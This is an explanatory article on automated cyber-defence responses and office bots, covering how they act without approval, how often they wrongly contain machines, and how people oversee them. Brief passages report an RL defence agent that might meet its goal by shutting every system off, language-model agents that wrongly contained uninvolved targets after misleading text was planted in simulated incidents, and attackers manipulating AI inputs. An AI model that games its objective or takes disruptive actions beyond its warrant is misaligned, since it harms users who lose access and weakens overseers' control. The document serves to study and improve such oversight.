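# Autonomous cyber defence and robotic process automation: how they act without human review, how they fail, and how they are overseen

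## What the two kinds of automation do

Organisations increasingly let software act on their computer systems without human approval. In cyber defence, security software watches for attacks and responds to them, for example by disconnecting a computer from the network or disabling a user's account. In office administration, robotic process automation (RPA) does clerical work by operating existing applications as a person would. It signs in, reads a screen, fills in a form and presses "save".

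### A laptop and an invoice

Suppose an employee working late opens a malicious attachment. The file starts a legitimate Windows program, which contacts an address the attacker controls and begins to fetch more code. The laptop runs endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records behaviour on each computer, flags attacks, and can kill a process or isolate the machine. EDR raises an alert. Someone in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to attacks, might look at the alert within minutes during the day, but a small company may have nobody on shift at two in the morning. The alert therefore starts a playbook, a predefined sequence of response steps that software runs when set conditions hold. This playbook isolates the laptop and opens a case for staff to review in the morning.

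Containment means cutting a suspected machine, account or address off from the rest of a network to stop an attack spreading. Isolation is one form of it. According to *Take response actions on a device*, a manual page for Microsoft's Defender product, an isolated machine loses its network connection but keeps its link to the Defender service, which continues to monitor it. A Windows user sees a notice about the disconnection, and staff can reconnect the machine with a button. Microsoft reports that in a daytime incident at the direct-selling company QNET, its "attack disruption" feature isolated a workstation 128 seconds after the first detection, without any action by QNET's analysts.

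The alert could also have been a false positive, meaning legitimate activity that a detector labels as an attack. An administrator's unusual maintenance script, for example, can resemble an intruder's commands. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% of them unread or unanswered. The share of false positives is less certain, since the same paper puts it at up to 80% in one place, 90% in another and up to 99% in a third. SOCs want automation because nobody can read that many alerts, but even at the lowest of these figures, software that isolated a machine on every alert would mostly cut off people doing their jobs.

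In the office case, a supplier emails a scanned invoice. A bot, meaning one RPA program that carries out one process, turns the image into text, picks out the supplier, date and amount, signs in to the accounting application and types these details into the right fields. *What is Business Process Automation Anyway?* (Vu, Leopold and van der Aa, 2025) describes the core idea as mimicking a user's mouse and keyboard. In the paper's invoice example, a clerk starts the copying, which makes the bot "attended". An unattended bot runs with nobody watching. It starts on a schedule or after an earlier step, as when the payment of an invoice triggers a bot that archives it. An organisation can also run the invoice copying unattended, and the bot may then enter a whole night's invoices before anyone opens the ledger.

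The bot works under a bot account, a non-human login with its own permissions. If the account has permission to change supplier records, the bot can change them, even if its designer never intended it to.

The blast radius of a mistake is the number of systems, users or records that one wrong action can affect. Wrongly isolating the laptop normally affects one employee, who cannot work properly until someone releases it. The blast radius is larger if the machine hosts others. Microsoft warns that isolating a server running its Hyper-V software blocks the traffic of every virtual machine on that server. A faulty step in the bot's work affects every invoice it touches before someone stops the bot.

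### Protecting data at the cost of access

The three standard aims of information security are confidentiality, integrity and availability, often called the CIA triad. In the U.S. Code (2011), Congress defined confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access to information and its disclosure, and integrity as guarding information against improper modification or destruction. Availability means that people can access and use information when they need it. InterPARES Trust's *NIST FIPS 199 2004* quotes a US federal standard that counts "the disruption of access to or use of information or an information system" as a loss of availability.

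That last definition fits the isolated laptop exactly. If the alert was right, isolation protects confidentiality by keeping an intruder from copying files out, and protects integrity by keeping the intruder from reaching other machines to alter or destroy what they hold. Because isolation works by disconnecting the laptop, it also disrupts access to an information system, whether or not the alert was right. The organisation therefore loses some availability in either case, and after a false positive it gets no protection in return.

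Automatic responses can do more harm on more important machines. Trend Micro, a security supplier, warns that response actions on critical endpoints could obstruct key operations, and recommends excluding such machines from certain actions. The advice is sensible, but it leaves automatic protection weakest on machines that attackers have good reason to target. Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026), in *COHORT*, hold that a control that breaks legitimate services is not fit to deploy, even if it disrupts an attack. Their experimental system uses language models to write network defences and tests them on a replica network. It rejects any defence after which a machine fails to reach another on the local network or to load a page from the internet. These checks are minimal, since both could pass while a payroll database was unreachable.

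Bots tend to harm integrity or confidentiality rather than availability. A bot can enter wrong amounts or copy personal data into the wrong file while every application stays up and every employee can still sign in. The owner of an isolated laptop will call the help desk, but a column of slightly wrong figures can stay wrong for longer because it has no owner to report it.

### Three questions inside the word "autonomous"

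*Autonomous Cyber Defense*, a 2023 study by Georgetown University's CSET and the Alan Turing Institute, drew on interviews with 23 experts and a literature review. It found that definitions of autonomy differed over the scope of the agent's tasks, the boundaries around it, its authority to act on its own decisions, and the role left to people. Asking separately who chooses an action, who approves it and who can reverse it clears up much of this confusion.

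In the laptop example, the engineers who wrote the playbook chose isolation, perhaps a year before the attack, and the software only detected that the conditions for it had been met. Somebody once approved the playbook, but nobody approved this particular isolation. An analyst with the right permissions can reverse it. Suppose instead that a language model reads the evidence and proposes isolating the laptop and resetting the user's password, and an analyst must press "confirm" before anything happens. The software now plays a much larger part in choosing the response but has much less power to carry it out, so calling either arrangement "more autonomous" tells a manager very little.

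An *autonomous response* is a defensive action that software takes on a live system without a person approving it. Even a ten-line script can produce one, because the definition depends only on whether a person approved the action. CSET defines autonomous cyber defence more strictly. It requires systems to compose their own courses of action from what they observe, so a playbook, whose steps are written in advance, would not qualify.

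The two common terms for human oversight describe whether a person must approve an action or can reverse it, but not who chose it. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse its actions.

Writers on security operations do not always keep them apart. Mohsin and colleagues grade SOC automation from Level 0, where analysts do everything, to Level 4, where they mainly audit and set policy. At Level 2 the software prepares a response and waits for approval before critical actions. At Level 3 it blocks addresses and isolates computers by itself while analysts supervise. The heading of Level 3 reads "Human-in-the-Loop", but the text beneath it describes analysts on the loop. Part of the trouble is that the framework puts everything on one scale. It defines human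 involvement H as the complement of autonomy A:

H = 1 − A, where A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, each between 0 and 1, and the two λ terms are weights. Complexity and risk lower autonomy, and trust raises it. When T is 1, however, the subtracted part is zero, so A equals 1 however risky the action is. A fully trusted system could then wipe a server with no one involved. The formula also has no separate term for whether anyone could undo the result, which oversight from "on the loop" depends on.

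A person on the loop is useful only if somebody is watching and the action can be undone. At two in the morning, the analyst who can release the laptop may be asleep. The release itself can also fail. Microsoft cautions that devices on networks that use web proxies might not recover from full isolation, and it supplies a script to force the release of isolated Windows machines that have stopped responding. With the invoice bot, an accountant can correct wrong entries once she knows which ones they are, but a payment that has left the bank is much harder to recall.

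Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI practice at the firm Dariel, told IT-Online that software should be allowed to isolate a single endpoint with little or no approval because staff can easily undo it, but should have less freedom as its actions become harder to reverse or have wider effects. Slankamenac expects that perhaps one or two per cent of immediate actions will be false positives that somebody has to reverse by hand. That is a rough estimate, not a measurement, but it suggests that an organisation that removes the approval step needs staff and time to reverse mistakes.

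### Four ways of choosing an action

The question of who chooses has more than two answers, because people can hand over the choice in parts.

A **fixed script** leaves almost no judgement to the software. Someone writes down each step and condition in advance, and the same input produces the same action every time. Playbooks and ordinary RPA bots work this way. Scripts are cheap to run and easy to inspect, but they break when conditions differ from what the author expected, for instance when a supplier redesigns its web portal and the "download" button moves.

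In a **statistical detector with a set response**, people choose the response, such as isolation, and a model learned from data determines when it applies. Some detectors learn from past examples that people have labelled as attacks or as harmless, while others learn what normal activity looks like on a network and flag departures from it. Both kinds produce a score, and the response follows when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but affects more innocent users. The models are also limited by their data. Mohsin and colleagues describe intrusion detectors that did well on known threats and worse on new ones. For a similar reason, a detector can mistake an unusual but legitimate task, such as a yearly data migration, for an attack.

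In **reinforcement learning**, people specify a goal as a number and the software works out which actions achieve it. An agent tries actions in a simulated environment, a program returns a score called the reward, and a second program adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. CSET gives the example of a simulated cart that has to keep a pole balanced on end by moving left or right. After many trials, the agent has a policy, a learned rule that turns each observation into an action. A defence agent learns the same way on a simulated network, where its actions might include cleaning a computer or setting up a decoy. The policy depends on the reward, which can leave out something people need, such as availability in the triad. CSET points out that an agent whose goal is to keep malware off all systems may achieve it by turning them all off.

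A **language-model agent** is a program in which a language model chooses each action and carries it out through software tools. People give it instructions in ordinary prose, along with a set of tools and permissions. It can read a log file, look up an address, and use the result to choose the next step. Because the agent chooses its steps as it runs, people do not need to plan the whole sequence in advance, but they also cannot review it beforehand.

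Frydman and colleagues use a slightly different classification. They count planning agents, which build a sequence of steps from a model of the network's current state, as their own type, and treat detection separately. Real products also combine methods. A statistical detector commonly triggers a script, and a language model can choose which script to run.

Giving an automated system more freedom to choose does not by itself improve its work. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, gave the same office task to a scripted bot and to a language-model agent. Each had to sign in to a laboratory's web portal, find a physician's patients by name, and download only their mammography and breast ultrasound reports. Both did the task for the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

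| | Scripted bot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on listed exams | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The agent's results also varied more between the two rounds. The researchers concluded that the script was better for a stable interface. That condition matters because the usual argument for agents is that they cope when a page changes. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small model and an old one by late 2026, so the gap in accuracy is weak evidence of how the strongest models would perform. The result is still a reason not to replace a working script merely because a more flexible tool exists.

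### What the two systems share, and where they part

A security tool and an invoice bot are very different products, but they can fail in the same way. The tool has permission to disconnect computers across a company, and the bot has permission to write to the company's accounts. Both also act faster than anyone can check. CSET notes that a defence agent loses its speed advantage if it must wait for approval at every step, and much the same is true of a bot meant to save a clerk's time.

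Both kinds of automation repeat their errors. A tired clerk might misplace a decimal point once or twice, but a bot with a faulty rule for decimal points will do it on every invoice that fits the rule. A detection rule that wrongly flags a common program as malware will flag it on every computer where the program runs. *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (GSA Office of Inspector General, 2024) warns that a bot at the General Services Administration, a US federal agency, could delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone noticed.

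Cyber defence usually leaves less time for human review than robotic process automation does. If an intruder needs five minutes to steal a password and move to a second machine, approval that arrives after ten is too late to prevent the move. An invoice can usually wait until morning, so an organisation can hold doubtful ones for a clerk with little disruption. Both have exceptions, since payroll has to go out on time and, as CSET observes, some attackers work slowly to avoid detection.

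Cyber defence also faces adversaries who look for ways to make it fail. When a bot misreads an invoice, the cause is normally a bad scan or a changed form, not someone trying to fool it. CSET warns that a skilled attacker can manipulate an AI system's inputs so that it makes a wrong decision of the attacker's choosing. If that decision is to isolate a machine, the attacker has used the defender's own software to cut people off from a machine they need.

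## How security software contains a suspected attack

Microsoft's account of the QNET incident gives the time, to the second, of each step from the alert to the isolation of a machine. The feature responsible, automatic attack disruption, identifies the machines and accounts that an attacker appears to be using and cuts them off without human approval. Staff can reverse the action afterwards, so this is human-on-the-loop oversight.

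### From the first signal to isolation

Detection starts with telemetry, the records that software on each computer sends back about which programs run, which addresses they contact and which settings they change. Defender adds records of sign-ins, email and cloud applications if the customer has installed the products that collect them. Microsoft says that detectors that rely on a missing product cannot work, so a customer with only some of the products has gaps in its protection.

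The QNET attack began like the one on the late worker's laptop. A user opened a malicious file, which fetched more code through a legitimate Windows program, in this case mshta.exe. The new code ran at 09:23:20. Within the same second, two Defender engines raised alerts, one because the commands were suspicious and the other because the activity looked more like an attack than ordinary use of the program.

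Neither alert triggered isolation by itself. Microsoft says attack disruption first combines signals from different sources into one incident, then identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls, and finally acts on them. Combining signals matters because an administrator's old script might also run mshta.exe, but an innocent explanation becomes less likely if the same account then signs in to servers it has never used. The software assesses the evidence using several kinds of model, including neural networks, small language models and graph models, which represent machines and accounts as points joined by links.

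At 09:25:02, 102 seconds after the alerts, the software decided to isolate the affected machine. It had found malicious code already running there under the user's login, but no other affected machines and no sign that the attack had spread. Microsoft explains that action against a user's account does not stop code already running on the machine. The software started the isolation playbook at 09:25:16 and finished at 09:25:28.

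About four fifths of the 128 seconds were therefore spent choosing a response. The 128 seconds also exclude anything that happened before the first alert. According to Microsoft's timeline, the user opened the file between 08:30 and 09:22, but its list of attack techniques gives the time as about 09:23:20. If the timeline is right, the attacker may have had a foothold for up to 53 minutes. Microsoft saw no malicious activity after the isolation, and suggests that waiting for a person could have given the attacker time to steal passwords. This is plausible, but a single success story chosen by the seller is not enough to establish it.

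### What each action blocks

Isolation is one of five main actions that attack disruption can take. The actions differ in where the block takes effect and how much they leave running. In the table, an "enrolled" machine is one that runs Defender and reports to the organisation's account.

| Action | Where the block takes effect | What it stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain device | On the other enrolled machines | Their traffic to and from the suspect machine | The suspect machine, and its traffic with anything not enrolled |
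| Isolate device | On the suspect machine | Most of its network traffic | Its local programs and its link to Defender |
| Contain user | On enrolled machines | Network logons, remote sessions and file access under the account | The account itself, and traffic that Defender judges legitimate |
| Disable user | In the directory that holds the account | New sign-ins with the account | The user's computer, with any malicious program on it |
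| Contain IP address | On enrolled machines | Their traffic to and from that address | The device at that address, and its traffic with anything not enrolled |

In device containment, the other enrolled machines block communication with the suspect machine, so the method works even on a visitor's laptop that has no Defender software. Microsoft says that details of a newly contained device can take up to five minutes to reach the other machines. If the device changes its address, those machines detect the change and block the new address. Microsoft recommends containing no more than 100 devices at once, because a longer list could slow the machines that enforce it.

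Containment depends on nearby enrolled machines blocking the compromised device's traffic. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), an independent blog post, gives the example of a compromised laptop in a coffee shop. No enrolled machine is nearby, so containment does nothing useful until the laptop returns to the office. Isolation would work in the coffee shop because Defender's software on the laptop enforces it.

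Automatic isolation is newer. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reported its arrival in May 2026 as a preview feature for end-user workstations. If a machine is offline, Defender retries the isolation command for three days, after which an administrator has to issue it again. If a machine sends all its traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel to the company, isolation also cuts its connection to Defender, which is supposed to stay open.

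The two actions against users differ in a similar way. Disabling a user suspends the account in Active Directory (the user directory on a company's own Windows servers), in its cloud counterpart Entra ID, or in both. Containing a user leaves the account enabled, but enrolled machines refuse its network logons and end its open remote sessions. Microsoft added this action in October 2023 and designed it to work whatever the account's privileges, so it stops attackers from using even a stolen administrator login to access other machines. Staff can undo user containment but cannot start it by hand.

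Some machines are too important to cut off completely. A domain controller checks every sign-in on a Windows network, and if it loses its connection, nobody can start work. For domain controllers and servers that look up or hand out network addresses, Defender blocks only particular ports (numbered channels for different kinds of traffic) and particular directions of traffic. This is a compromise between full isolation and Trend Micro's advice to exclude critical machines from certain actions. The service keeps running, but the attacker can still do whatever the open ports allow.

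Microsoft has since moved towards acting earlier. Its "predictive shielding" restricts users and machines it predicts an attacker will reach, so some of them may never have been compromised. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced "vulnerability shielding", which protects systems with known flaws until staff can install a permanent patch. During an active attack, it applies its controls without approval. The feature is in preview but is on by default.

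### Notice and release

After Defender acts automatically, its incident page shows a yellow banner, a tag reading "Attack Disruption" and a label on each affected machine or account. Staff who subscribe to incident emails also see the tag there. iTnews reports that Mac and Linux users do not get the isolation notice that Windows displays, so to them the isolation looks like a broken network.

Microsoft advises staff to finish the investigation before they release a machine or re-enable an account, because the attacker could otherwise resume the attack. Undoing user containment requires the Global Administrator role, which Microsoft tells customers to reserve for emergencies, so an analyst on the night shift may well not have it. The small-business edition requires only the Security Administrator role.

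Blocks also expire. Automatic isolation lifts after a set period, and Defender releases a contained user within five days. The time limit prevents a forgotten employee from being blocked indefinitely, but it can also restore an intruder's access. If nobody has cleaned an isolated machine by then, it returns to the network unchanged. Staff therefore need to know which blocks are still in force. Defender shows this in a separate status column because its main log records only past actions.

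Another automated system can lift a block by accident. Some companies run a script that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. Microsoft warns that, during an attack, such a script could re-enable an account that attack disruption had just disabled.

### What the 99% measures

Customers have good reason to hesitate before letting software do all this. Microsoft's main answer is its claim that it maintains a confidence level of 99% or higher for containment actions.

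The number is a measure of precision:

precision = correct detections / all detections

Microsoft classifies each detection as a true or false positive by combining the outputs of machine-learning models, signals from its various products and expert judgement. It classifies at least 99% of the detections behind containment actions as real attacks. The data come from customers' live systems, which makes them better evidence than a laboratory test.

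The figure does not count missed attacks, so a detector that fired only in the most blatant cases could score very well. It also does not show whether the software's response to a real attack was proportionate. Because it describes Microsoft's detections as a whole, a company whose administrators work in unusual ways could see many more errors. trackr.live makes this point and adds that Microsoft has not published false-positive rates for the feature across its customers. Microsoft also measures accuracy with its own classifiers, and if these make the same mistakes as its detectors, a wrong isolation will count as a correct one. How many people a 1% error rate affects depends on how often the software acts, which the next section covers.

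Before a detector can trigger any action, Microsoft runs it in audit mode, which records what it would have flagged. If the detector passes, Microsoft releases it to a small group first, then more widely. Microsoft's experts continue to review the results and monitor around the clock for odd behaviour. These precautions are sensible, but customers have to trust that Microsoft's pass marks are adequate.

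Customers can also exclude particular users, addresses and groups of machines. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* lists five automation levels for a group of machines: "full", three "semi" levels that require approval for some or all repairs, and "no automated response". Attack disruption contains suspected attacks without approval even at the strictest "semi" level. Only "no automated response" exempts the group, and it also switches off automated investigation. To leave attack disruption altogether, a customer must open a support case and explain why. The customer then receives the alerts, but the software takes no automatic action.

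### Writing the rule, or choosing a mode

Microsoft decides what counts as enough evidence for attack disruption to act, but a customer who writes a playbook makes that decision themselves. *Configure Simple Response for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, a guide by the security company Alert Logic, describes how an administrator lists any machines to exclude, chooses isolation as the response, connects the product to Microsoft's directory, and chooses when to respond. The result is a rule of the form "if this kind of incident occurs on a machine outside this list, isolate it".

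The part of the software that isolates a machine can be very small. *Microsoft Defender For Endpoint*, a ready-made playbook from the security supplier Palo Alto Networks, takes a machine's name, address or identity number and a choice between full and selective isolation, with full as the default. It includes a script to test whether the connection to Defender is available, another to test for errors, and the command that isolates the machine. None of these steps tests whether isolation is wise, which is left to whatever rule calls the playbook.

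Microsoft argues that playbooks of this kind react to single alerts and need constant manual tuning. The criticism is fair for a simple rule, though Microsoft has a product to sell. Elastic's *Isolate a host* explains how to attach isolation to a detection rule, and cautions that it can disrupt legitimate users or block critical business processes. One advantage of a playbook is that the customer can read it. After a wrong isolation, an engineer can find and change the responsible condition the same day. Attack disruption leaves a full log, but only Microsoft can correct the models behind it. For a company like QNET, with a small security team, attack disruption may still be the better choice, since a rule that nobody has time to tune will not stay accurate for long.

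Many products let the customer choose among three modes. In alert-only mode, the software only notifies staff. In ask-first mode, it proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. In act mode, it acts without approval. Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* describes a checkbox that switches between ask-first and act modes. In act mode, isolation lasts one day unless the customer sets another period.

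Check Point's automation responds to serious infections that Defender has detected, without going through Microsoft's attack disruption. A company that runs both has two automatic routes to isolation, and Microsoft's 99% figure applies only to attack disruption.

A product's mode can also depend on the severity of the alert. ThreatDown isolates a machine automatically only when it rates the activity as critical, and sends a notification for activity rated one level lower. Automatic isolation is on by default for new accounts. Microsoft's small-business edition also turns on attack disruption by default. Most small firms probably keep these defaults, and they are also the least likely to have someone available at all hours to reverse a mistake.

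### How fast intruders move

The case for act mode rests on how fast attackers move. The usual measure is breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first machine they enter to another. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, found that criminal groups took 29 minutes on average in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. AlgeriaTech's *The Speed Metric That Should Terrify Every CISO* (2026) gives the company's earlier averages as 84 minutes in 2022, 62 in 2023 and 48 in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026) reports a similar average of 34 minutes, and a fastest case of four minutes, from incidents at customers of ReliaQuest, a rival firm. The fastest data theft ReliaQuest recorded took six minutes.

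These companies sell fast response, and their breakout times cover only intruders who reached a second machine. Still, the times reported by two firms with different customers were within five minutes of each other.

The 128 seconds at QNET would be much faster than the average intruder and nearly two minutes faster than the quickest one ReliaQuest reported. It would be slower than the quickest one CrowdStrike reported. Device containment might be too slow even for ReliaQuest's four-minute case, since notice of the block can take five minutes to reach the other machines.

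Other measurements show slower attacks. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* analyses more than 750 major incidents in over 50 countries. According to AlgeriaTech, attackers in the fastest quarter of those incidents went from entry to stealing data in 72 minutes, down from 285 a year earlier, but the median across all incidents was two days. In a typical case, then, if an alert was raised and someone read it, that person had time to approve a response.

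*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. Intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a network before detection, up from 11 the year before. For espionage and for North Korean workers hired under false identities, the median was 122 days. Containing the intruder ten minutes sooner makes little difference in such cases, because the difficulty is noticing the intruder at all. Sophos (2026) found a median of three days, and said it had fallen partly because defenders were reacting faster. The two companies have different clients, and some of Sophos's clients pay it to monitor their systems continuously.

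Sophos also found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files to extort payment, outside business hours. A 40-hour working week leaves 76% of all hours outside it, so attacks launched at random times would produce a figure almost as high. Whether or not the timing is deliberate, most ransomware starts when few people are at work.

Good measurements of how long analysts take over an alert are harder to find than measurements of intruders, but the volume of alerts gives some idea. A survey cited by Mohsin and colleagues put it at 4,484 a day. If each alert needed five minutes, an assumption made only for illustration, one day's alerts would fill about 47 eight-hour shifts. Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's specialists receive more than 14 million possible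 signs of attack a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 signs. No team of people could do that sorting by hand. Most of an alert's delay is therefore likely to be time spent waiting for an analyst to open it.

Security teams have still hesitated to automate their responses. Paul Nguyen, who runs the security start-up Permiso, told CRN that someone who takes down the chief executive's email worries about getting fired. In the same article, Gonen Fink of Palo Alto Networks suggested fully automating the response to known threats and leaving new ones to people.

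Mandiant's data make that division harder to apply. Many criminal groups now specialise. One breaks in, often with a malicious advertisement, and passes its access to another that steals data or launches ransomware. Kutscher puts the median time between entry and hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, compared with more than eight hours in 2022, largely because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The second group may still wait before using them, but it no longer needs time to set up.

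Kutscher therefore advises defenders to treat routine malware alerts as urgent warnings of a second intrusion. This conflicts with how cautious products work. ThreatDown isolates machines only for critical activity, and Microsoft waits until several signals indicate an attack. Isolating machines on routine alerts would stop more hand-offs but also produce more false positives.

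## When containment hits legitimate users and machines

How often an automatic response hits the wrong target depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose a company's systems record 10 million events a day, such as a program starting or a user signing in, and 10 of these events are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 of the rest. That sounds excellent, but on an average day the results are:

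attacks caught = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 9,999,990 × 0.00001 ≈ 100

precision = 9.9 / (9.9 + 100) ≈ 9%

If the software isolated a machine after every alarm, about ten in every eleven isolations would hit somebody doing legitimate work.

Catching more attacks barely improves precision. A detector that caught all ten would still raise the hundred false alarms, so its precision would be 9.1%. For 99% precision, the detector can raise only one false alarm for every 99 attacks it catches, or one every ten days at this company. Over 10 million events a day, that is a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100 million, a thousand times lower than the rate in the example.

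People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the condition is. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test for it is right 99% of the time, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security. He imagined a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

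Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that the field still did not clearly understand how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

Containment can hit legitimate users and machines even when the detector has made no mistake. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them were true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 49% correctly matched a detection rule, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. A more accurate sensor would not remove those alerts, because ruling out an attack requires knowing why someone did something, and the logs often don't record that.

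### Why a second signal may add little

Microsoft's 99% figure is more plausible than the arithmetic above suggests, because Defender's attack disruption combines several signals before it acts. Suppose two detectors each flag 1 in 10,000 harmless events, ten times the rate of the detector in the example, and the software acts only when both flag the same event. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag only 1 in 100 million harmless events (10,000 × 10,000). Together they then reach 99% precision, and they still catch 98% of attacks if each catches 99%.

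This works only if the detectors make different mistakes. If the second detector also fires on one in ten of the first one's false alarms, the combined false-alarm rate is 1 in 100,000 and precision falls to about 9%.

Separate warning signs are likely to mislead together because one harmless cause can produce several of them at once. *SecODD* (2026), which adapts safety rules for self-driving cars to cyber defence, gives an invented but realistic example. A defence agent sees a burst of file renaming on an important server, a typical sign of ransomware, so it isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes the account that the server's software uses. The renaming was part of an approved bulk migration, and customers lose a service. *SecODD* recommends requiring two independent indicators of ransomware before containment. They need to be independent because a migration can also cause heavy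 disk activity and large transfers at strange hours. In this example, a record of planned changes would have been more useful than another alarm about the same files.

The way software adds up its evidence also matters. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built a simulated company with 200 people and about 415,000 logged events a day. Several of the detection systems Canale tested keep a risk score *r* for each user or machine and update it whenever a signal of weight *w* arrives:

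new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

The formula treats each signal as independent evidence. Four weak signals, each with a weight of 0.3, raise the score from 0 to 0.76, past the alert threshold of 0.7. If all four come from a single maintenance script, the software has counted one piece of evidence four times.

Canale reduced the problem by giving much less weight to signals from rules that fire often. False alarms fell from 290 a day to 30, while the system found the same 62% of attacks. The software also needs an inventory of which laptop belongs to which person. Without it, false alarms rose by 64%.

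### How often containment is wrong in practice

Security vendors do not appear to publish how often their products wrongly isolate machines or block accounts at customers' sites. It would be useful to know how many wrongful containments occur per thousand machines per month, and how long people wait to regain access. The available evidence comes from laboratory tests and simulations, which cannot substitute for those figures.

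AV-Comparatives' *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test* (2025) comes closest to measuring this among the product tests. The laboratory graded 12 products on the costs each would impose by blocking or reporting too much. Seven had no such costs, two had low costs, two moderate and one high. The grades do not show how many wrong actions each product took. The laboratory puts the cost of failing its accuracy check at $1.76 million a year, based on a 2015 estimate adjusted for inflation.

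MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, includes harmless activity in its product evaluations. According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, products from three of the 11 vendors in the 2025 round blocked some of it. SentinelOne, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks did not take part. MITRE also dropped one planned attack test because the attack was too hard to distinguish from legitimate administration. If the test's designers cannot tell the two apart in their own laboratory, an automatic response in a working company will sometimes confuse them.

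William Booth, who manages the evaluations, told CyberScoop that some vendors in the previous round had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. Microsoft reported zero false positives, which is a good result, but the test was too small to measure rare errors. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024) describes 20 harmless actions in the detection phase and 30 in the protection phase. A product that wrongly flagged one in twenty such actions would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none of the 50. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 100 million, a tester would need about 300 million harmless events with no false alarms. MITRE's harmless actions are probably harder to classify than ordinary events, so the error rates for the two are not directly comparable.

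Tests of everyday software are more reassuring. SE Labs (2026) found that false positives were not an issue for any product in its July test of business security software. AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026) makes zero false alarms on common business programs a condition of certification. But vendors can check their products against common programs in advance. A program that one company wrote for itself is much more likely to trigger a false alarm, and no public test includes it.

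In Canale's simulated company, software that contained suspects automatically took 16 actions a day, 2 of them (about one in eight) against harmless activity that resembled an attack. Under a stricter policy, it took 14 a day, of which 1.3 (about one in eleven) were wrong in this way. The simulated company suffered far more attacks than most real ones do, with 73 in one test run of a day and a half. With fewer attacks and the same amount of harmless activity, a larger share of the actions would be wrong.

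Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, had four language models respond to simulated incidents. Depending on the model, they took at least one wrongful containment action in 45% to 82.5% of the incidents. The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they often contained uninvolved targets as well. These percentages are weak evidence of how current products perform in ordinary use, because newer models have since replaced all four and Barnes put misleading text into every incident.

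### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

The best-known recent case of wrongful blocking did not involve a detector misreading anybody's behaviour. It began with a clean-up job at Microsoft.

Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory of user accounts, can warn a company that criminals have obtained an employee's password. Microsoft collects stolen names and passwords from criminal forums, police seizures and other sources, and compares them with the passwords that customers' employees currently use. An alert should go out only if there is a match, so Microsoft's documentation describes it as verified, not probabilistic, and Entra marks the user as high risk. The customer's access policy may then require a new password or block the user completely.

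Microsoft's notice to customers, which Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) reproduces, gives this sequence:

1. On Friday 18 April, Microsoft discovered that its internal logs contained some users' refresh tokens. A refresh token lets an application keep a user signed in without asking for the password again. Microsoft normally logs only information about the tokens, not the tokens themselves.
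2. Microsoft corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens as a precaution. It had no indication that anybody had gained unauthorised access to them.
3. The invalidation accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked.

Access policies then locked the users out. Administrators reported an error code for Entra's Conditional Access, which enforces a customer's sign-in rules. The policies worked as intended for users flagged as high-risk, but they could not detect that the alert did not involve a stolen password.

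SOCRadar's *Microsoft Entra Account Lockouts Explained (FAQ on the MACE Credential Revocation Alerts)* (2025) collected administrators' reports from an online forum. One managed service provider said that nearly a third of its user accounts had locked, and another reported receiving more than 20,000 alerts overnight. Microsoft gave no figure more specific than "a small percentage of users".

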